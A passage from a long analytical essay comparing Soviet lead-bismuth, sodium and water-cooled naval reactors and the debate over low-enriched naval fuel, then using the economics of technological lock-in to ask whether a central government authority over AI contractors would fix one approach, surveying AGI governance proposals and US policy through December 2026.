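The Soviet navy ran liquid-metal reactors at sea from the 1960s to the 1990s. In the early 1950s, its engineers started with the same two options as the Americans. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow worked on pressurized water and an institute in Obninsk worked on liquid metal, according to *Technical and Proliferation-Related Aspects of the Dismantlement of Russian Alfa-Class Nuclear Submarines* (Rawool-Sullivan, Moskowitz and Shelenkova, 2002). This division of work makes it hard to accept Norman Friedman's claim that a single organization developed the Soviet submarine reactors.

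The Obninsk institute chose a lead-bismuth alloy instead of sodium. The alloy reacts very little with air or water, so a leaking steam generator does not start a violent reaction. It boils at about 1,670°C, so the reactor does not have to operate under high pressure. Lead-bismuth offered the main advantage of sodium without the danger that Rickover thought made sodium unfit for a ship.

The alloy had other drawbacks. It solidifies at about 123°C, a higher temperature than sodium does. When neutrons strike bismuth, they produce polonium 210, which is dangerous to inhale and has a half-life of 138 days. Lead-bismuth can also corrode steel unless its dissolved oxygen is kept at the right level. Too little oxygen causes the steel to lose its protective oxide layer, while too much forms solid lead oxide, which can block the passages through the core.

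Soviet engineers needed about fifteen years to learn how to control corrosion by lead-bismuth coolant. At 650°C, coolant with the right amount of oxygen did no visible damage to fuel cladding in several thousand hours. Coolant with too little oxygen corroded through a steel wall 5 millimetres thick in about 20 hours, according to Zrodnikov, Chitaykin and colleagues in *Use of Russian Technology of Ship Reactors with Lead-Bismuth Coolant*. For two or three years, nobody could explain why some test pieces dissolved while others looked untouched. Two scientists then built a sensor that measured the dissolved oxygen. Crews added only about 100 grams of air or oxygen a year to 50 tons of coolant, or two parts in a million, according to Toshinsky (2018) in *The First in the World Reactor with Lead-Bismuth Coolant (Facility 27/VT)*.

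These engineers also thought the Americans had chosen the wrong metal. Zrodnikov and colleagues write that sodium failed on the Seawolf because it reacts with water and oxygen, and that American researchers had also worked on lead-bismuth but gave up because they could not solve the corrosion problem. Both papers come from the institute that developed the Soviet reactors, so they are a good source for what went wrong. But the institute hoped to sell the technology for power stations, which makes the papers less reliable on whether the coolant was to blame.

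### The K-27 and the Alfa class

The K-27, an experimental ship with two reactors, was the first submarine to use lead-bismuth coolant. By May 1968 lead oxide had built up in the coolant, partly because air had got in during repairs. The coolant needed cleaning, but the navy sent the ship on an exercise over the crew's protests, according to *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants* (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006). A steam generator leak then made the problem worse. Oxide blocked part of one core, and that reactor's power fell to 7 percent.

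The operating instructions did not cover this situation. The operator followed his commander's orders and spent about half an hour pulling out control rods to try to restore power. Some of the fuel melted, and nine men died. The navy never returned the submarine to normal service and eventually sank her in the Kara Sea.

The Soviet Union nevertheless built seven Alfa-class submarines with lead-bismuth reactors. The submarines were meant to reach a target before information about its position went out of date, so the designers wanted a small hull and a lot of power. The Alfas had titanium hulls, highly automated machinery and a top speed of more than 40 knots. They were noisy and lightly armed, and could stay at sea for only about fifty days.

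A submarine could exceed 40 knots without a liquid-metal reactor. The Soviet K-222, which had a titanium hull like the Alfa's, set the submarine speed record of almost 45 knots with two pressurized-water reactors. But she was more than twice as large as an Alfa, and her reactors produced 354 megawatts of heat, compared with 155 for the Alfa's. A compact reactor, with help from automation and a small crew, let the Alfa approach the same speed at a much smaller size.

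The Alfas were hard to keep in port because the crew could not restart the plant if the coolant froze in the reactor. The navy built a station at the Alfas' base to supply steam for heating, and supplemented it with steam from a ship and a floating barracks. This arrangement broke down in the 1980s. After that, the Alfas still in service had to run their reactors continuously, with crews aboard to watch them, until the navy retired the submarines in the 1990s. Rawool-Sullivan and colleagues report that the navy never refuelled an Alfa.

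Toshinsky disputes some of this. He says later tests showed a plant could survive repeated freezing and melting, because the alloy hardly changes volume when it solidifies. The engineers worked out a safe way to thaw a reactor and tried it on one from the K-27. The navy retired the submarines before it put the method into practice.

Two Alfas had serious accidents. In the first ship of the class, corrosion cracked small coolant pipes in the early 1970s. Other pipes blocked repairs, and the navy took her out of service. On another Alfa in 1982, corroded steam-generator tubes let steam into the liquid-metal coolant, and about 150 litres of radioactive coolant spilled into the reactor compartment. The crew's radiation doses were within permissible limits, and a shipyard replaced the whole compartment.

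Zrodnikov and colleagues blame lead-bismuth for the K-27 accident but not for these two. Their account of the first Alfa casts some doubt on this. Part of the moisture that corroded its stainless-steel pipes came from poorly welded steam-heating tubes, which were there to keep the coolant from freezing. The steam condensed, picked up chlorides from the insulation and dripped onto the pipes. Wet insulation has caused similar damage around pressurized-water reactors, so this kind of corrosion was not unique to lead-bismuth plants. But a water-cooled plant would not have needed those heating tubes. There is a better case for not blaming lead-bismuth for the 1982 accident, because the wrong chemical treatment of the boiler water ruined the steam generator.

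### Building the ships before the answers came in

The Soviet program had a full land prototype, which first sustained a chain reaction in December 1958. It revealed many of the faults that later appeared at sea. Coolant began to leak soon after operation started, again because wet insulation had corroded the pipes. Repairs took about a year. When a welder began work on a pipe contaminated with polonium, airborne polonium rose to 14,000 times the permitted level.

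The engineers later tested the type of steam generator chosen for the Alfas on the prototype. Its tubes vibrated against the bars holding them in place until the round tubes became six-sided "like a pencil," as Toshinsky puts it, and then leaked. A smaller model had shown no such wear. By then, seven submarines with the same steam generators were well into construction. According to Toshinsky, nobody dared to ask the authorities to stop work. They agreed to replace the generators only after further tests and the trial operation of the first ship.

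In *Lead-bismuth cooled reactors* (2022), Troyanov, Toshinsky and colleagues attribute the early failures to strict deadlines that left almost no time for the necessary research. The equipment for cleaning the coolant was ready only when the Alfas were nearly finished, so the navy put some of it on shore and connected it to each submarine once a year.

Rickover had taken a similar risk when he built the Seawolf at the same time as her prototype. The Soviet experience supports his later rule that a new reactor should be tested on land first. It also suggests that a prototype helps only if the builders can act on what they learn from it. It is weaker evidence against lead-bismuth itself, because the seven Alfas went to sea with many of the problems of a first attempt.

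### What the Soviet accident record can show

Reistad and Ølgaard reviewed 110 incidents on Soviet and Russian nuclear ships, some of them trivial. In six, the core lost its cooling and the fuel was damaged. One of these happened on the K-27, four on other submarines and one on a civilian icebreaker. There were also five runaway chain reactions, all on submarines with water-cooled reactors. The reactors had been shut down for refuelling, repairs or tests, and their safety systems were not working.

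Only eight of the 245 nuclear submarines that the Soviet Union built, about 3 percent, had lead-bismuth reactors, but they had one of the five submarine accidents in which the core lost its cooling. This may have been bad luck. If five such accidents were spread at random over 245 submarines, the chance that at least one would hit a group of eight is 1 − (237/245)⁵, or about 15 percent. A fairer test would count years of operation instead of ships, but there would still be too few accidents to tell whether lead-bismuth reactors were more prone to them.

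The review also lists three cases in which coolant solidified, which can happen only in a liquid-metal plant. Counting the two Alfa accidents, three of the eight lead-bismuth submarines had reactor trouble that ended or interrupted their service. That is a poor record, but the same navy also had serious accidents with water-cooled reactors.

Soviet experience shows that keeping lead-bismuth coolant liquid and clean would have added work that a water plant does not require, but we can't infer from it how the coolant would have performed under Naval Reactors, with its training and inspection.

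The Soviet navy eventually chose water-cooled reactors too. Rawool-Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to safety, maintenance trouble, accidents and improvements in pressurized-water reactors. The Soviets tried liquid metal for much longer than the Americans had and reached the same decision, which is the best evidence that Rickover's choice was sound. But the two decisions were not completely independent. Water-cooled plants had become the standard in both countries, so each improvement in them made the liquid-metal plants look worse.

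### Sodium reactors on land

Civilian reactors provide better evidence about sodium, the coolant that the Seawolf used. One of them, the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. Its steam generators had double-walled tubes, like the Seawolf's, but of a different steel. In thirty years the sodium and water never leaked into each other. This supports Loewen and Roseborough's claim that better materials could have fixed the Seawolf's leaks.

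Larger plants have had mixed results. Russia's BN-600 began producing electricity in 1980 and had more than two dozen sodium leaks in roughly its first fifteen years, some of which caused fires. It has still been available roughly three-quarters of the time. Its steam generators consist of many separate modules, so operators can shut off a leaking one and keep the reactor running. Japan's Monju reactor did much worse. A sodium leak and fire in December 1995 kept it shut for more than fourteen years, and it ran only briefly before the government abandoned it.

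These power stations avoid one of the Seawolf's worst problems by using a second loop of sodium. The radioactive sodium from the core heats clean sodium, which heats the water. If a steam generator leaks, workers do not have to wait for sodium 24 to decay before they can reach it. A power station has room for the extra loop and spare modules, but a submarine has very little.

Engineers still use sodium to cool reactors. The BN-600 and its larger successor, the BN-800, were running in 2025. In December of that year, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its safety review for building a sodium-cooled power station in Wyoming, designed by the American company TerraPower. The sodium there will heat molten salt, which will make steam elsewhere on the site. This arrangement is meant to keep the sodium away from water, as General Electric tried to do with mercury seventy years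 earlier.

### The dispute over uranium fuel

The rejected option that matters most today is to keep the pressurized-water reactor but change its fuel. American naval reactors use weapons-grade uranium, which is more than 90 percent uranium 235. Critics want the Navy to use low-enriched uranium, which is less than 20 percent uranium 235 and not practical for a bomb.

The Alfa class shows why they worry. Each of its reactors is thought to have held about 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. After the Soviet Union broke up, a factory in Kazakhstan still had 581 kilograms of it, reportedly left over from the Alfa program. The building was insecure, and staff tracked the uranium by hand in books. In 1994 the United States flew it to Tennessee. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium 235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so the factory had enough for about twenty.

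American naval fuel is much better guarded, and the critics are more concerned about the example it sets. International rules let a country without nuclear weapons withdraw uranium from inspection while a naval reactor is using it, and other countries may ask for the same fuel the Americans use. This concern has become more pressing because Australia is to receive submarines that use highly enriched uranium. In November 2025 the United States also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear submarines and agreed to help it look for fuel.

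Naval Reactors objects that low-enriched fuel would take up too much room or run out too soon. Fuel enriched to just under 20 percent needs almost five times as much uranium as fuel enriched to 93 percent to contain the same amount of uranium 235. Some of the extra uranium turns into plutonium, which also produces energy, but not enough to make up the difference. Designers can make the core larger, find a way to pack more uranium into the same space, or refuel the ship more often.

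In a 1995 report to Congress, the office argued that using low-enriched fuel in existing submarines would require more refuelling, and therefore more submarines to keep the same number at sea. *Life-of-Ship Reactors and Accelerated Testing* (Moore, 2017) says the office judged this too expensive. The office later became more open to the idea that a new kind of fuel might work. A government research plan of July 2016 estimated that developing one would take about fifteen years and cost about $1 billion. In March 2018 the secretaries of energy and the Navy told Congress that they did not want to go ahead, because the reactor would be less capable and more expensive. Congress continued to pay for some research anyway.

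France already uses low-enriched uranium in its submarines, and its newest class needs refuelling about every ten years. French shipyards refuel through a large hatch, while American yards have to cut open the submarine's pressure hull and weld it shut again. A navy can therefore operate nuclear submarines on low-enriched fuel, but the fuel might not suit the larger and more powerful American submarines, and adding such a hatch to them might be expensive.

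### Cores that last as long as the ship

The Navy's strongest objection is that it no longer wants to refuel submarines, now that the Virginia class has cores meant to last the ship's 33-year life. Moore, a nuclear engineer who wrote his report for the Federation of American Scientists, accepts that avoiding refuelling saves a great deal of money. Refuelling could keep a submarine out of service for eighteen months or more. A life-of-ship core would be more expensive only if it cost more than two ordinary cores and the refuelling between them.

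If refuelling takes eighteen months, a submarine that refuels once in 33 years is out of service for 4.5 percent of its life, and a fleet of sixty would need about three extra submarines to keep the same number available. If shorter-lived cores required three refuellings, each submarine would be out of service for almost 14 percent of its life and the fleet would need nine or ten extra. At the 2017 price of about $2.7 billion each, those nine or ten would cost roughly $25 billion. The true figure would probably be lower, because shipyards usually combine refuelling with other repairs and a French-style hatch could shorten the work.

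Low-enriched fuel has a better chance on aircraft carriers. Their current cores last about 25 years, and the Navy already plans to refuel each ship once in its fifty-year life. A carrier also has more room for a larger core.

Moore worries more about the safety of life-of-ship cores than about their cost. When workers refuel a reactor, they can inspect the fuel and the steel vessel around it. In civilian power stations, these inspections have sometimes revealed serious damage. The Navy may be unable to make them on a sealed submarine reactor for more than thirty years.

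The Navy relies instead on accelerated testing, in which engineers try to reproduce decades of wear in a few years. They can run a part under harsher conditions until it fails, or run it for some multiple of its expected life to see whether it survives. This is harder with nuclear fuel than with ordinary machinery. Fission turns uranium into other elements, and neutrons damage the surrounding metal. Some of the new elements also undergo radioactive decay over many years, which a short test cannot speed up.

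A leak in the fuel would probably cause financial loss rather than deaths, though replacing a core could cost a significant fraction of the submarine's price. A broken reactor vessel would be much worse but is far less likely. Refuelling is also risky, because imperfect new welds would weaken the Navy's confidence in the hull. The Virginia, the first submarine of its class, joined the fleet in 2004, so no life-of-ship core in the class has yet served its full 33 years.

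Moore wants an open review that compares life-of-ship cores with the Navy's earlier practice and with France's, though he does not claim that the Navy made the wrong choice. Almost all test results are secret, and Naval Reactors is the main judge of an alternative to its own design, as it was with the gas-cooled reactor in the 1950s. But this time another navy has used the alternative for decades, so outsiders can compare the two.

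### What the Navy never tested

Nobody can calculate the price of a sodium-cooled or gas-cooled fleet from this evidence, because the Navy never built a second sodium plant or any gas-cooled one. Mann's finding about cost per ton gives a rough idea of the possible savings. Suppose that a propulsion plant makes up a third of a submarine's weight and that another reactor type made the plant 20 percent lighter. The submarine would then be about 7 percent lighter. At the same cost per ton, that would save about $40 million on a Los Angeles-class submarine priced at $600 million, or about $2.5 billion on all sixty-two.

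The Navy would have had to use that saving to pay for developing the new reactor, a land prototype, separate training and a second set of suppliers. A lighter plant might also have allowed a smaller hull and increased the saving. But Mann found a constant cost per ton only among submarines of similar design, and a new kind of plant could have cost more. The House subcommittee thought the Soviet Union had put far more resources into the Alfa than the United States was spending on its own submarine development.

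Most of the missing evidence is about second and third attempts. The Nautilus's reactor improved greatly after 1955, and Soviet engineers solved some of the worst problems with lead-bismuth coolant after the K-27 accident. A second American sodium plant, with different steel and a clean sodium loop, might have been reliable but too bulky for a submarine, or it might have needed too many repairs to be worthwhile. Engineers could have found out in the late 1950s with a new steam generator and a few more years of running time on the prototype at West Milton.

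## How an early choice of technology becomes hard to reverse

A second sodium plant would have cost the Navy much more in 1965 than in 1957. By 1965 it had dismantled its only sodium prototype and improved its water-cooled plants. A technology can gain this kind of lead even when everyone chooses sensibly at each step. Economists worked out how this happens in a market with many buyers, but the Navy was a single buyer.

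### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, early chance events can commit a market to one technology, which may be worse than its rivals (*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, 1989). An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the mathematics in full.

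Suppose a market has equal numbers of two kinds of buyer. Before anyone has adopted either technology, one kind values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, while the other values A at 8 and B at 10. Each adoption of a technology raises its value to later buyers by 0.1, because experience leads to better versions. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, choose the technology worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

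If n(A) people have adopted A and n(B) have adopted B, a buyer who started out preferring A compares 10 + 0.1n(A) with 8 + 0.1n(B). B is worth more to this buyer once 0.1 × (n(B) − n(A)) is greater than 2, or when B leads by more than 20 adopters. From then on, both kinds of buyer choose B, and its lead grows with every purchase. In the same way, if A gets more than 20 adopters ahead, every later buyer chooses A.

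Until then, each purchase moves the lead up or down by one, like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. One technology eventually gets 21 adopters ahead, after an average of 441 purchases (the square of 21). Each starts with a 50 percent chance of winning, but if B gets a lead of ten, its chance rises to 31/42, or 74 percent. A government could create such a lead with a few early orders.

Once A is well ahead, a small subsidy cannot bring B back. When A leads by 50 adopters, a buyer who initially preferred B values A at 3 more than B, so a subsidy must exceed 3 to win that buyer back. When A leads by 100, it must exceed 8. A subsidy for B should therefore come early, while a small one can still change buyers' choices.

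Neither technology is better overall in this case, so the outcome is arbitrary but harmless. Arthur's 1989 paper gives another example, in which the market picks the worse technology. All the buyers are alike, and technology B starts out worse than A but improves faster. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reprint the figures for this example in *Path Dependence*.

| Earlier adopters | Value of A | Value of B |
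|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

Suppose buyers choose in turn between two technologies, A and B, that each become more valuable as more people adopt them. The first buyer takes A, which is worth 10, over B, which is worth 4. This makes A more attractive to later buyers, while B stays at 4 because nobody has tried it, so everyone chooses A. If A's value rises by 1 and B's by 3 with every ten adopters, the first hundred buyers gain 1,450 in total from A. They would have gained 1,750 from B, but no single buyer had a reason to choose it first.

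Critics of Naval Reactors could say that water worked first, but that sodium or gas might have improved more with the same attention. Arthur could choose how much each technology would improve in his example, but nobody knows how much a sodium-cooled submarine would have improved.

Lock-in also depends on how long the technologies keep improving. Arthur found that two technologies can share the market if both stop improving. Water-cooled submarine cores kept improving for decades, so a rival had to improve faster to catch up.

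### A government office as the only buyer

In Arthur's model, buyers act separately, and nobody pays them to try an undeveloped technology to benefit later buyers. But Naval Reactors chose for the whole fleet. An office that planned to buy a hundred plants and knew the figures in the table would choose B and accept poor early results, because its own later ships would benefit. Rickover made a similar investment in water when he paid for large-scale zirconium production. A lack of coordination between buyers therefore cannot explain why the Navy stayed with water.

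The obstacles to changing course were inside the program. *Path Dependence*, an entry in EH.Net's encyclopedia of economic history, gives three conditions for lock-in that the economist Paul David identified. The parts of a system depend on one another, costs fall as its scale grows, and the investments are hard to reverse. Naval reactors met all three:

- **Staff skills.** Engineers who had spent their careers on water could predict how a new water plant would behave. They would have had to learn much of this again for sodium or gas.
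- **Test sites.** A land prototype serves one kind of plant, so each new type needs its own.
- **Suppliers.** Manufacturers made pumps, valves and fuel for water-cooled plants. A few orders for another kind would have cost more per part.
- **Training.** A second reactor type needed its own instructors and training plant, and its crews could not have moved freely to other ships.

All of this made the next water plant cheaper than the first plant of any other kind, though it didn't make water a better coolant. An office could compare the full costs honestly each time and still choose water, even if sodium would have been better had the two started out equal.

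Unlike Arthur's separate buyers, a government office can pay to keep an alternative technology in development. Arthur himself suggested that a central authority could do this for promising but less popular technologies, but he warned that it would be hard to predict which would prove worthwhile and that exploring many would be expensive. In 1957 the Navy could have kept sodium as an option quite cheaply, since it already owned the prototype and the spare core.

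However, a single buyer can make a mistake harder to correct. In an ordinary market, an inventor can try another customer if one says no, but General Electric and its partners had no other navy to sell their gas-cooled reactor to.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with bad technologies, but they are less confident about decisions made outside markets. If the state or the military controls the proceeds, they write, the people who would gain from an improvement may have no way to pay for it, and poor solutions could last a long time. They had despotic governments in mind, whereas Rickover had to ask Congress for money every year. But Congress relied heavily on his advice about reactors, so its control of the budget was a weak check on his technical choices.

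### From submarines to power stations

Arthur's model fits civilian power stations better, because many separate utilities bought them. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan used them as a case of lock-in. Most of the world's power reactors use light water, which is ordinary water. Cowan wrote that light water dominated the market even though people considered it inferior to other technologies. He attributed this largely to the Navy, which had adopted light water early and developed it heavily, giving the technology a long head start by the time utilities began to buy reactors.

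The history of the first plants supports him. In 1953 the government turned a reactor project for an aircraft carrier into the country's first large civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and put Rickover in charge. The plant began producing electricity in December 1957. Westinghouse, which had developed the reactor at Bettis, later sold larger pressurized-water plants to utilities. From 1963, Westinghouse and General Electric sold about a dozen light-water plants at fixed prices. They lost money on these plants but gained customers and experience.

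Government money was also very important. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 percent of federal research and development just after the war and about 10 percent by the early 1960s. On average, around 40 percent of the Commission's share went to power reactors. The study also found that utilities ordered most of the existing American plants before they had real cost figures from the earliest commercial ones. They had to rely largely on the manufacturers' promises, whereas Arthur's buyers know what each technology is worth when they choose.

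The Navy had less influence on General Electric's civilian reactors, which grew out of experiments at Argonne and make up about a third of American nuclear plants. These reactors boil water inside the core, an arrangement Bettis had rejected for ships. They still benefited from the zirconium industry Rickover had started, because their fuel also uses the metal.

Other countries began with different reactors. France built gas-cooled power stations in the 1950s and 1960s, then switched to light water around 1970. Its engineers knew gas cooling well, so the switch is some evidence that light water was cheaper. But by then American manufacturers were building many light-water plants, and their head start may explain the lower price. Canada developed heavy-water reactors and still uses them, so an alternative could survive with long enough government support.

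Cowan's weakest claim is that light-water reactors were inferior. By 1990 engineers knew the faults of light-water plants from hundreds of examples, while some rival designs had hardly run. Rickover's warning that paper reactors look simpler and cheaper than real ones applies to this comparison too.

### Whether lasting dominance proves an error

Liebowitz and Margolis replied to this line of argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They argue that a technology can last because of an early choice even if that choice was not a mistake. They mention nuclear plants as one of the technologies supposedly chosen in error, but they do not examine the history of reactors.

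Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three situations. An early choice may last and do no harm, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on. It may turn out badly when nobody could have known better at the time. Or people may have known about a better option that they could afford, and failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider only the last a real failure. They also take the cost of switching into account, so a company is right to keep old machinery as long as running it costs less than buying and running something new.

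They argue that an early lead is often less decisive than Arthur's model implies, and their main example is the home video recorder. Sony's Betamax went on sale in the United States two years before VHS, but VHS tapes could record for longer, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By 1983 Betamax had only 12 percent of the world market. Unlike a family choosing VHS, however, the Navy could not buy a finished alternative. It would first have had to develop a sodium plant with better steam generators.

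Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that the owner of a promising technology can sell it cheaply to the first buyers and recover the money later. Light-water vendors did this with the fixed-price contracts of the 1960s. General Atomic tried to sell large gas-cooled plants to utilities in the early 1970s, but the utilities cancelled their orders. An alternative therefore did get a chance in the civilian market, though only after light water was well established.

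Liebowitz and Margolis argue that nobody can refute the claim that electric cars would be better than petrol cars if engineers had worked on them throughout the twentieth century, because nobody knows what those engineers would have discovered. Claims about how well a second or third sodium-cooled submarine would have worked are impossible to refute for the same reason. But water's long success also cannot prove that it was the best choice, because engineers never did as much work on its rivals.

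Who makes the comparison also matters. Advocates of the Dvorak keyboard often cite a Navy study that found it much faster than the standard keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis discovered that the keyboard's inventor, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, had supervised the study and that the tests were biased toward his keyboard. Rickover's staff were also judging a competitor to their own design when they assessed the gas-cooled reactor, though there is no evidence that they rigged the assessment.

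### Paying for two approaches at once

The surest way to avoid an early mistake is to try more than one approach before choosing. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson argued that parallel development is most worthwhile when nobody can tell in advance which design is best and when early tests are cheap and informative. The buyer can then start several projects and finish only the most promising.

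Suppose two approaches each have an even chance of working, independently of each other. Both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 75 percent. There is also a 25 percent chance that both work, in which case the buyer can choose the better one. A third approach would raise the chance of at least one success to 87.5 percent, so each addition helps less than the one before.

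Trying a second approach helps less if both share a weakness. Both of Rickover's submarines came from the same shipyard and depended on the same office, so a mistake by the shipyard or the office could have delayed both submarines. In the table, each approach still has a 50 percent overall chance of working, but there is now a possible flaw that would make both fail. The table also uses an assumed cost of $100 million per approach, so adding the second doubles the total cost.

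| Chance of a flaw that ruins both | Chance that at least one works | Value a success must have to justify the second project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 75 percent | $400 million |
| 20 percent | 69 percent | $533 million |
| 40 percent | 58 percent | $1.2 billion |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | No value is high enough |

The last column is the cost of the second project divided by the extra chance of success it adds. With independent approaches, $100 million buys an extra 25 percentage points, so a success must be worth at least $400 million to justify the second project. If there is a 50 percent chance of a shared flaw, the two approaches succeed or fail together and the second adds nothing. These figures leave out the benefit of choosing the better design when both work.

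A patient buyer can wait and try the second approach only if the first fails. If the two are independent, the chance of success is still 75 percent, but the average cost falls from $200 million to $150 million. The drawback is the delay if the first approach fails. Rickover wanted a submarine at sea by January 1955, so he had a good reason to develop water and sodium at the same time. Once the Nautilus was running well, sodium was much less urgent, and the Navy could have continued the work slowly and cheaply.

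Early tests can reduce the cost further. If the first tenth of the spending on each approach were enough to show which was better, the buyer could test both and finish one for $110 million. Early reactor tests were rarely that conclusive. The faults in the steam generators of both the Seawolf and the Alfa class appeared only at full size.

### Three tests for naval reactors

Whether the Navy was locked in or simply chose the better reactor depends on three checkable facts: whether anyone tried the alternative at full scale, whether it lost because of its performance, and whether the Navy could have returned to it at an acceptable cost. The answers differ for sodium cooling, gas cooling and low-enriched fuel.

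| Alternative | Tried at full scale? | Dropped on performance? | Could the Navy have gone back to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium cooling | Yes, on land and at sea | Mostly | Cheaply in 1957, at much greater cost after the prototype had gone |
| Gas cooling | No | Only on predicted performance | Yes, for the price of a first prototype |
| Low-enriched fuel | In French submarines, but not in American ones | Only on predicted performance | Still possible, but expensive |

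The Navy gave sodium a fair first trial and decided against it in 1956 because a water-cooled plant worked better, not because of lock-in. Lock-in became a factor later and helps to explain why the Navy never went back to sodium, since a second trial soon became much more expensive.

The Navy could still have afforded another sodium prototype, since the government paid for several new water-cooled ones in the following decade, including the one for the Narwhal. Whether another sodium prototype would have been worth the money depends on the size of the fleet. If a new kind of plant saved $40 million on each submarine and the changeover cost $1 billion, the Navy would break even after twenty-five submarines. At $20 million each, it would need fifty. The sixty-two submarines of the Los Angeles class would have been enough in either case, but nobody had good evidence that sodium would save any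 money.

The case for lock-in is stronger for gas cooling than for sodium, because Naval Reactors rejected gas without building a plant. The rejection may well have been right, since the gas-cooled reactors that utilities later tried did not replace water-cooled ones.

Low-enriched fuel is the only one of the three that the Navy is still seriously debating. Switching to it becomes harder each time the Navy builds a submarine with a core meant to last as long as the ship, so the easiest time to switch is before the Navy designs the reactor for a new class.

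## Would a central technical authority over AI contractors fix one approach?

Suppose a government, or several together, decided to develop advanced AI as a public project. Private AI companies would do the work under contract, and a government office would approve or reject their designs, as Naval Reactors did with Westinghouse and General Electric. No government has set up such an office, but several authors have proposed parts of one.

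### Who has proposed it

At least two proposals name Naval Reactors as the model for an AI authority, but both concern the military's own use of AI rather than the companies that develop the most powerful models. In 2020 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned that the United States might be losing the AI race with China through its own lack of urgency. "I would recommend that we adopt a Naval Reactors-type model," he told Breaking Defense (*We May Be Losing the Race for AI with China*, 2020). Under his proposal, an AI organization would have the same authority over the armed services' AI standards that Naval Reactors has over the nuclear fleet. War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* calls for a similar organization within the Navy.

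The proposal closest to the contractor arrangement is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It describes a project, founded by the United States and eight allies, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founding countries would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and own the resulting models. They would also agree to ban training of the most powerful models outside the project.

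The members would vote on which company to hire, when to release a model, and what limits to place on its "model spec," the document that says how it should behave. They would not vote on the model's internal design, but an office that chooses the company, pays for the computing and owns the result could easily influence the design too. The author calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

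The project's model is Intelsat, an international organization founded in the 1960s to own and run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

Other proposals would go further. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international institution to develop advanced AI and a worldwide ban on anyone else developing it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project under direct American government control, in which a board of technical experts would have to approve the training of each new model. She does not say whether this would be a good idea. Belfield (2025),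 in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership that would gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects.

Writers disagree about whether the government should control AI development at all. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take over the companies, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for political control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that centralizing AGI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very uncertain.

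### What the United States had done by December 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as a voluntary agreement under which the companies would police themselves. Each developer also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside its laboratories, according to Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

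Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force for coordinating federal policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

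The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond to them, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. The force will also review the government's current arrangements for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. It will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and none of the tasks above involves approving a company's design.

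In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. It will also advise on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation," according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force deals mainly with misuse of AI and has no part in designing it.

The strongest proposal from within the industry came on November 30, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined possible legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and that the government could block training or release if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety. Companies would also wait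 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

Amodei's plan was an outline rather than a bill. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Amodei's rules would give the government much less control over design than Naval Reactors had. Companies would still choose and pay for their own designs, and the government could only reject the results. Rickover's office could also withhold the money for an alternative, or choose a solution and press the contractor until it agreed.

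### How control of computing power would work

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, so a government can control who trains them by controlling the chips. Belfield suggests that governments could allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

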